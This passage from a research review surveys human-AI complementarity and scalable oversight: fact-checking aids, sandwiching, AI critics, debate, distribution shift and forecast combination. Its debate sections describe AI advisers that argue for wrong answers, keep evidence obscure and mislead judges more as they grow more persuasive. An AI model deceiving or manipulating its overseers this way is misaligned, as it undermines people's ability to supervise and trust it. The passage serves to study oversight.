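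Only one version significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Participants who saw the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the unassisted group. Where the AI's verdict was correct, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, they did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

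Seeing the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped people more when the AI was right, raising accuracy to 86%, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding the AI's confidence did not fix this over-reliance. Showing the verdict and confidence without the reasoning also led to over-reliance, while the verdict alone caused no significant over-reliance.

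The quotations may have helped because the AI did the slow work of searching and left the conclusion to the person. A quotation can also be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Some support comes from a question-answering study by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), in which people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it listed its sources.

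*Beyond Accuracy* tested several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for useless confidence and 1 for perfect confidence. Each 0.1 increase in AUC went with a gain of about two percentage points over the better of the person and the AI. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' result for confidence, but both findings can be true. Jain's team had already used confidence to pick out the doubtful sentences, so it could give their participants little more help in deciding which of those verdicts to believe.

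The best form of help also changed as people got better at the task. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full analysis with verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than no help. Practised raters may find much of the same evidence themselves, so the AI has less to add.

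Practice could also account for part of the table's apparent two-point gain from showing evidence, from 89.3% to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues measured the higher figure in a round open to people who had taken part before, and compared it with unassisted raters from the first round. With practised but unassisted raters, routing reached 90.3%, although fewer people voted on each sentence.

### Answering before seeing the advice

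An easier change is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt automatic acceptance of advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in 2021, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from their work that such techniques reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions.

Forcing does not always help. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This is a serious weakness, since those people presumably need the interruption most. Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment also found no clear benefit from answering first.

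Reducing over-reliance doesn't always improve decisions either. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. If answering first leads the person to reject four more of the AI's 20 wrong answers but also four more of its 80 right ones, accuracy stays the same. The more accurate the AI is, the more selective the extra rejections have to be to improve accuracy. Committing to an answer first does not obviously make people more selective.

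People then need an easy way to check the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A completed crossword is easy to check but hard to produce, so showing the solution is useful. An explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend gives the reader almost nothing to check. Many of the tasks in this literature resemble the defendant example, which may be why explanations have such a poor record.

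Another proposal is for the system to make no recommendation, but to give evidence for and against each possible answer and leave the choice to the person. Miller called this evaluative AI in 2023. The evidence-only help in the fact-checking study was similar, though it did not sort the quotations by which answer they supported.

### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

People can check a chatbot's answers themselves by asking follow-up questions. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether that is enough to get reliable answers from an unreliable model. They used an approach called sandwiching, which requires a task that the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare those answers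 with the experts' answers.

The model was an Anthropic chatbot with 52 billion parameters, weak by current standards. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. A five-minute limit prevented anyone from reading the whole story.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
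|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did much better than either they or the model did alone. They described their methods in their notes. On exam questions, they asked for specific facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a false answer wouldn't influence them. They also asked whether each option was true or false, each time in a new conversation, and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them. They came to trust the chatbot's facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

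The experiment was small. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer from each group, leaving four. That person did far better alone than the model did, which would have defeated the purpose of sandwiching. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. This might have taught them when to trust the chatbot, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted session.

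Recchia and colleagues later re-analysed the data and offered a less flattering explanation for the exam results. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly than those who exchanged one or none. This fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the chatbot's answers to the rest. The strategy produces complementarity whenever people know the answers to some questions that the model gets wrong, and it requires no skill at detecting errors. Its benefit shrinks as models answer more questions correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the chatbot was useless. It also doesn't explain the results on the stories, where people could check the chatbot's claims against the text.

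Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, and GPT-3.5's direct answers were right on three of them. Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. The second score was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's direct answer every time, even though the researchers had taught them the questioning strategies from the earlier experiment.

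Questioning did sometimes work. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. A more capable model would contradict itself less often, so people can't count on finding errors this way.

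### AI critics and guides to checking

An AI can point out what might be wrong, so that people don't have to think of the questions themselves. An AI critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to find bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people using it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also say that a critic that reports more problems tends to report more imaginary ones. A person could in principle filter these out, if they can recognise them.

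In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time to check. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of points to look up, such as the exact meaning of a particular Lojban word, which GPT-4 had also written. Experts confirmed that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one item on the list would probably point a non-expert in the right direction.

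The lists made no difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting GPT-4's answer every time. After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. If so, telling people where to look is not enough, because they already expect a particular answer when they start looking.

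### Debate between two advisers

Debate is meant to counter this by giving the other answer an advocate. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. Each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the method should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people, mostly student debaters from New York University, in the role of the AI systems. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. In each turn, a debater could include a short quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer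 half the time.

The judge decided when to stop. To discourage endless debate, the researchers scored judges by

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops when 80% sure of the correct answer scores −0.32. If two more rounds would raise this to 95%, the score would be −0.07 − 0.10 = −0.17, so continuing is worthwhile. The score is highest, on average, for judges who report what they really believe.

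Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong decisions after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong decisions after a consultancy, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence obscure. With more skilled debaters and advisers, the first problem would become less common and the second more common.

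*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, supports this prediction for language models. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did, because becoming more persuasive helped advisers more when they were defending a wrong answer. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, however, debate did no better than a single adviser, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

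Consultancy is a weak baseline, though. The researchers made the adviser wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. A judge who always believed a real model with 90% accuracy would be right 90% of the time, which is more than the judges achieved with debate. The experiment therefore shows that debate helps people who have good reason to distrust their adviser. It doesn't show complementarity, because the debaters had read the whole story and could have answered most of the questions by themselves.

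### When debate helps

Debate has also failed in some studies. In two from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later work and finds that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

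Hidden information matters because it lets debaters show the judge evidence the judge could not have found. Suppose the question is whether a captain betrayed his crew, and one debater quotes him promising to hand over the ship. The other debater can quote the next page, where he tells the crew that the promise was a trick, and the judge can see at once why that page matters. If the judge already has the whole text and time to read it, the debaters can add only interpretation, which the judge has no special way to verify. Because debate depends on better-informed debaters, two models may also produce equally good arguments for two wrong answers on a problem no model can solve.

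The one-turn debate that Jain and colleagues tried on difficult sentences is one such case. The AI was unsure of the answer, and the raters could search the web. Reading one analysis for each verdict did not make raters follow the AI's mistakes, but it did not help them when the AI was right either. The two analyses also doubled the amount of text, so raters may have ignored them. Recchia and colleagues got slightly better results when some chatbot users first read the model's arguments for both answers. These users were more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. They scored 73%, still no better than accepting the model's answer every time.

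Two recent experiments tested whether debate can change people's minds when they start out wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues used debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and each participant judged one debate.

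Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. It went from 51.3% before a consultancy to 48.8% after it, which is consistent with no change. But the percentages imply only about 90 judges for the debates and 80 for the consultancies, and the debate group started lower. The nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance, and 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

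When Carro and colleagues took a vote among people who had read the same debate, weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate first added nothing. Of all the judges who had read debates, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. A supervisor could accept the more confident judgements and recheck the others, much as Jain and colleagues did with the AI's confidence.

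Supporters of automation can reply that a model could also be the judge. In the COVID-19 experiment, language models assigned particular backgrounds and beliefs judged debates with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement about 85% of the time without a debate, when the researchers did not tell it to hold a belief about the topic. Reading a debate seemed to lower its accuracy, although the drop was not statistically significant, while GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weaker AI judges in a related setting, where their verdicts serve as training rewards. The value of debate to an AI judge therefore depends on the model and the setting, but on these questions the AI judges were already more accurate than people were after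 a debate.

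## Does help hold up outside the model's training data?

Better assistance matters most where a model makes many mistakes, and a model should make more of them the further a case is from its training data. A hopeful argument is that people would have the most to add on these cases, because they draw on general knowledge gathered over a lifetime and so should get worse more slowly than the model, or not at all.

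Suppose an AI is right on 80% of familiar yes-or-no questions but only 60% of unfamiliar ones, while a person is right on 70% of both. If the person correctly answers half of the questions the AI gets wrong in each set, they could correct the AI on 10% of familiar questions and 20% of unfamiliar ones.

The argument works only if the person notices that the AI has become less reliable. Suppose they have learned to follow the AI in 90% of disagreements. This habit raises their accuracy from 70% to 79% on familiar questions but lowers it from 70% to 61% on unfamiliar ones. They would do better to ignore the AI on the unfamiliar questions, but they may have no reason to suspect this.

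The argument also assumes that the person's own knowledge carries over to the new cases, which may not be true either.

### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested the argument on three tasks, using small models they trained themselves. Two tasks used defendants' records. The ICPSR task was to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be re-arrested or miss a court date, and the COMPAS task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The third task, BIOS, was to pick a person's profession from five options after reading a short online biography.

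The researchers trained a simple linear model for each task on defendants aged at least 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS), or on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unfamiliar cases. For each task, 1,296 online workers each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group worked alone, and five had various kinds of AI help. The table gives accuracy for people alone and the AI alone.

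| Task | Person, familiar | AI, familiar | Person, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI performed 7 to 13 points worse on unfamiliar cases, though Liu and colleagues had deliberately chosen the splits that reduced its performance most. Its lead over people shrank from 20.6 points to 8.2 on the biographies and from 5.5 to 1.6 on COMPAS. On ICPSR, its 7.5-point lead disappeared.

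But people got worse too, by about five points, on both sets of younger defendants. Half of the defendants in each test set had reoffended or broken the terms of their release, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On the younger defendants, the person and the AI were both close to guessing, so neither could help the other much. People's own accuracy held up only on the biographies, where the AI was still much more accurate.

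People with AI help did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks, and also on unfamiliar biographies. On unfamiliar defendants they did about as well as the AI, and sometimes slightly better, but never by a statistically significant margin. The gap between assisted people and the AI narrowed, consistent with the hopeful argument, but no form of help produced complementarity.

It is less clear whether participants noticed the AI's weakness. In ICPSR, they agreed with its wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes on cases unfamiliar to the model. However, participants who never saw the predictions also made judgements that matched the wrong ones less often for younger defendants. They couldn't have been detecting the AI's errors, so at least part of the difference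 must come from how people's own judgements happened to differ from the model's.

Participants tended to agree with the AI slightly more often on short biographies, although it was less accurate on them. Liu and colleagues suggest that people felt less sure of themselves with so little to read. Turning to the AI was sensible because it was still right on about 77% of the short biographies, but it would have been harmful if the model had done badly on them.

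### Why interactive explanations did little

Liu and colleagues hoped people would understand the model better if they could experiment with it. Some participants could change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the model's prediction changed. Others saw only fixed highlighting of the features that most influenced its prediction.

On the two defendant tasks, people who could experiment were more likely than people with fixed highlighting to find the AI's help useful, but they were no more accurate and no less likely to agree with wrong predictions. On the ICPSR task, they also named age and type of offence more often as reasons for their decisions, and earlier convictions less often, although earlier convictions were among the best predictors.

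Interviews with 15 people who tried an early version suggest some reasons. Some barely used the controls or didn't know what to do with them. Others found the model's patterns baffling. For example, the model predicted that defendants facing a violent charge were more likely to keep to the terms of release, but one participant expected the opposite. Perhaps people facing serious charges are more careful because they have more to lose. When a pattern looked wrong, participants tended to reject the prediction, whether or not the pattern was sound.

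Such explanations also have a more basic problem on unfamiliar cases. Changing a defendant's age from 40 to 20 shows what the model predicts for a 20-year-old, but not whether its training data included any 20-year-olds or whether the prediction is accurate. Liu and colleagues propose that future systems could show how closely a case resembles the training data, which would address the problem directly.

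In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on a model when they know that the data have shifted. Telling people about the shift would fill the gap in the hopeful argument, because they would no longer have to discover it themselves. But whoever tells them has to know about it, which is easy when a researcher has left out the younger defendants on purpose and much harder with a commercial language model whose training data are secret.

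### How hotline staff corrected wrong scores

People have sometimes recognised a model's mistakes without being warned. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk calls, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

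The county later discovered a fault that had given the tool wrong values, often zeros, for some records. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

Staff investigated 66% of calls with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. They were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls that staff had investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The staff's decisions therefore matched both the recalculated score and what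 the visits found.

The staff did take the tool into account. Among calls that would have deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. They also missed some of its errors, and still investigated most of the calls it wrongly labelled. There was no clear sign that they corrected for scores that were too high but below the top range.

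De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff noticed the wrong scores mainly because they had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still showed the correct values. A low score looks odd to anyone who reads a file full of earlier reports. Staff may not have needed to realise that the score was wrong, though. If they formed their own view from the records and gave the score only some weight, their decisions would still have moved towards the correct score.

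Experience probably helped too. These staff had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. Reasons might have exposed the fault, or they might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to read the records. The researchers had only past decisions to study, so they couldn't test any of these explanations.

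The hotline evidence is encouraging, but it concerns a tool that received wrong inputs. The tool's formula still worked and would have given a better score with the right inputs, which the staff could see. When a population changes, the inputs are correct but the formula no longer fits. Comparing the score with the file then reveals the problem only if the person also knows how the new cases differ from the old ones. Someone who hears that a man has broken his leg has that knowledge, but the online workers who judged younger defendants mostly lacked it.

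### Two experiments with consultants

Two other experiments used a language model, GPT-4, and seem to contradict each other. Both took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and used tasks designed to be beyond what GPT-4 could do alone. These tasks were new to the model in the sense that it was unreliable at them, but nobody can say how far they were from its training text.

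Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026; first circulated in 2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The frontier is the boundary of what a model can do, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better results.

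The task outside the boundary was a case about brand strategy. Consultants had figures in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews, and the interviews contained clues that changed what the figures meant. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clues in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

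Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave consultants data-science tasks that BCG would normally assign to a specialist. Most participants had never written code. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 and had 20 minutes of training in it. The other had the same amount of training in Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and similar public resources. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction.

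Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. Those with ChatGPT who already had some coding skill did as well on coding and statistics as BCG's data scientists did without AI. On prediction, even consultants with ChatGPT scored far below the data scientists. If ChatGPT really couldn't complete the tasks alone, these results show complementarity, although Wiles and colleagues compare the consultants who used it with people who had no AI.

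The size of the gains is less certain than it looks. The paper reports 573 consultants in its abstract, but 986 participants and 487 submissions in its introduction. With so many dropouts, the two groups may no longer be comparable. For example, the real gains would be larger than reported if struggling consultants were more likely to give up without ChatGPT, and smaller if they were more likely to give up with it.

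Access to the same model helped with one kind of task and harmed the other partly because of what the consultants could do alone. Most of them could solve the brand case, so they had little to gain from the AI and a lot to lose. If GPT-4 nearly always got the case wrong, the opportunity was over 80%, far larger than in most experiments in this literature. But a team would still have done best by ignoring the AI and scoring about 84.5%, because the AI would have added almost no right answers. On the data-science tasks, few consultants could have reached a good answer alone, so they lost little by following ChatGPT even when it was wrong.

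The models' failures also took different forms. In the brand case, GPT-4 could produce a complete recommendation with correct arithmetic and no sign that it had misread an interview. Wiles and colleagues chose problems that needed a person's input at several steps, although ChatGPT could do and explain the parts well. Consultants could keep the goal in mind, ask for one part at a time and put the parts together. Some failures were probably easy to see, because users can tell when code doesn't run and ask again. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so this explanation is an inference from how the tasks differed.

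It does fit with Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people and a model can sometimes answer questions together that neither would get right alone. In the brand case, by contrast, most consultants could already find the right answer themselves, but they needed a reason to reject the model's answer.

The data-science result is therefore evidence that help can extend to tasks a model cannot finish, at least when the model is good at the parts. It is weaker evidence about tasks whose parts are also unfamiliar, because models can learn about code and statistics from a large amount of public writing. Both experiments also used a model that is now several generations old. They show two ways help can succeed or fail, but they don't show which tasks current models get wrong.

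### Why people misjudge where a model will fail

Using the model did not help consultants learn its limits in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. Before and after the tasks, participants guessed which questions GPT-4 could answer correctly. Afterwards, those who had used ChatGPT guessed less accurately than those who had not, and they were more overconfident about what it could do.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) offer an explanation in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* People can't test a model on everything, so they generalise from a few answers. Vafa and colleagues compare this to how we judge other people's expertise. Someone who can answer university physics questions can almost certainly do school arithmetic, but a language model that can answer the same questions may not be able to.

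A more capable model can give users a lower share of right answers if its successes lead them to trust it too widely. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question. A user who tries the first soon learns to ask it only about arithmetic, and gets 100 right answers to 100 questions. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask 100 questions in each, they get 200 right answers out of 300.

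To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not revise their estimates. They were more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers trained a small language model on these judgements to predict what people would believe about other pairs of questions.

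They then compared the predicted beliefs with the real performance of eight models. For each question, the score was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on questions the model gets wrong. A user with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). If misplaced trust is 99 times as important as missed help, for example, the user should be 99% sure. The table gives average scores, rescaled so that perfect beliefs would score 1.

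| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when both kinds of mistake mattered equally and lowest when misplaced trust mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models after seeing a little of their work.

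The differences in the last column are small, though. At that setting, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.379 means that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, compared with 61% for the much weaker Alpaca. The overall level is more striking than the ranking, because for all of these models, people would on average expect a right answer where the model was about to give a wrong one.

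The survey was also limited because participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate, didn't know which model had given it, and were judging models that are now obsolete. People who use a model every day have much more evidence to judge it by. But the consultants had hours of practice with ChatGPT and still had a worse idea of its limits afterwards, so more use does not guarantee better judgement.

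Without feedback, people may judge a model by whether it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. This shortcut is reasonable if the model is about equally good at everything, but it can mislead people on an unfamiliar task, because the cases they feel sure about are likely to be the ordinary ones.

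Even accurate feedback on a model may not help if it comes from cases unlike the new ones. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that a model's record on one dataset is an unreliable guide when its performance differs on new data. The hotline staff avoided this problem because they could check each score against the family's records instead of judging it by the tool's past success.

### Combining forecasts when the AI's record is unknown

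If people can't tell how reliable a model is on a new task, a cautious formula might still get some benefit from the model. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when this is possible. They use "complementarity" to mean doing better than the person alone, which most other papers would call augmentation.

The paper considers someone forecasting a number, such as the effect of an experiment that nobody has run yet. The forecaster knows how accurate their own forecasts tend to be. They can also ask the AI for as many forecasts as they like and compare them with their own. But they don't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth, because finding out would mean running the experiments. They want a rule that is sure to reduce their average squared error, whichever of the plausible answers turns out to be correct.

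The rule is to take their own forecast and add a small multiple of the AI's, with both measured as distances from the average outcome. Whether such a rule exists depends on three quantities:

- δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, a measure of how far they rise and fall together.
- γ is the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's.
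- u is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's forecasts leave unexplained.

In the basic version of the model, where errors follow a normal distribution, a safe rule with a positive weight on the AI exists only if

γ < δu

and the best such rule is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error by at least (δu − γ)²/V, where V is the variance of the AI's forecasts.

Suppose outcomes and the AI's forecasts each have a variance of 1, the person's forecasts explain half of the variation in outcomes (u = 0.5), and δ is 0.4. The person's average squared error is then 0.5.

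| Highest plausible covariance of errors (γ) | Guaranteed reduction in squared error | As a share of the person's error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.2 or more | None | 0% |

If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any AI whose forecasts are known to follow the truth to some minimum extent can help. If they tend to make the same mistakes, this guarantee soon disappears, and it disappears faster for a good forecaster. Someone whose forecasts explain 90% of the variation would need γ to be below 0.04 in this example, so the guarantee mostly benefits people whose own forecasts are poor.

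A forecaster who knew the AI's record could improve their own forecasts using almost any new information in the AI's. The strict condition therefore comes from uncertainty about the AI, which is greatest on new kinds of task. Better training in how to weigh advice would not remove the condition, because it applies even to a perfectly rational person.

Byun and Wilder checked whether recent models meet the condition that human and model errors are unrelated or opposed. They compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 on questions about future events, and with those of GPT-5-mini on the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. The errors were positively correlated in both cases, strongly for the events and more weakly for the experiments (0.22).

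They then tried to make the models err differently by changing the instructions, for example by asking them to predict and correct people's mistakes. Only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation. In that one, they told GPT-5-mini to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The model's forecasts of the survey experiments became less accurate on their own, but combining them with people's forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6%, compared with 3% for its ordinary forecasts. An AI can evidently become a better adviser even when its own forecasts get worse, but prompting was an unreliable way to achieve this.

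### Carrying a combination to a new topic

A team could avoid much of this uncertainty by using topics where it already has the answers to learn how much weight to give people's forecasts and the model's, then applying the same weights to a new topic. Byun and Wilder tested this by leaving out one topic at a time and fitting the weights on the rest. For comparison, they fitted a second set of weights on half of the data from the left-out topic, then tested both sets on the other half.

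The table shows five of the ten topics from the survey experiments. The errors are average squared errors, in thousandths.

| Topic | Formula from other topics | Formula from the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Gender norms | 14.03 | 14.40 |
| Immigration attitudes | 2.94 | 0.47 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 20.46 | 13.28 |

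The borrowed formula did about as well as the local one for agenda setting and gender norms, but its error was more than six times the local formula's for immigration and for race and ethnicity. The results for questions about future events were also mixed. On questions about prices, the borrowed formula did much better than the local one (0.178 against 0.343, where lower is better). But the local formula was a poor standard there, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. It probably had too little data to learn from.

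This is evidence of the danger that Peng, Garg and Kleinberg identified with their theorem, that a combining rule that works in one setting can fail in another. However, the topics were not necessarily new to the model, even though they were new to the formula. The survey experiments took place between 2016 and 2022, so the model's training data may have included accounts of some of them. The test also compared the borrowed formula only with a local one, so it doesn't show whether the borrowed formula, with six times the local one's error, still did better than the person alone.

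Byun and Wilder looked at one possible way to tell in advance which topics are safe, a measure of how people's forecasts relate to the AI's that anyone can calculate before the answers are known. On the questions about future events, large changes in this measure sometimes accompanied changes in performance, but not consistently. Among the survey experiments, the measure changed most for studies of political representation, yet the borrowed formula did at least as well there as the local one. For now, the dependable way to find out whether a combination works on a new topic is to check it against some answers from that topic.

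## Forecasts and open research problems, where no answer existed to train on

Forecasting questions eventually provide answers for checking combined human-AI judgements. They are also a clean test of whether a model can do more than remember, because neither the model nor the people it competes with can know the outcome yet. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sees no risk of contamination in ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions about the future. The questions may still be of a familiar kind, even though their answers are new.

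### The Brier score

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong by itself, so researchers score forecasts by how far they are from what happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Suppose someone gives an interest-rate cut an 80% chance and a rail strike a 30% chance. If the cut happens and the strike doesn't, the score is (0.2² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.065. If both happen, it is (0.2² + 0.7²)/2, or 0.265. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

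Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 100% can expect 0.30.

The score also makes it easy to work out when two forecasts are worth combining. Give a weight of w to one source and 1 − w to the other, and call their separate scores B₁ and B₂. If D is the average squared difference between their forecasts, the mixture scores

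wB₁ + (1 − w)B₂ − w(1 − w)D

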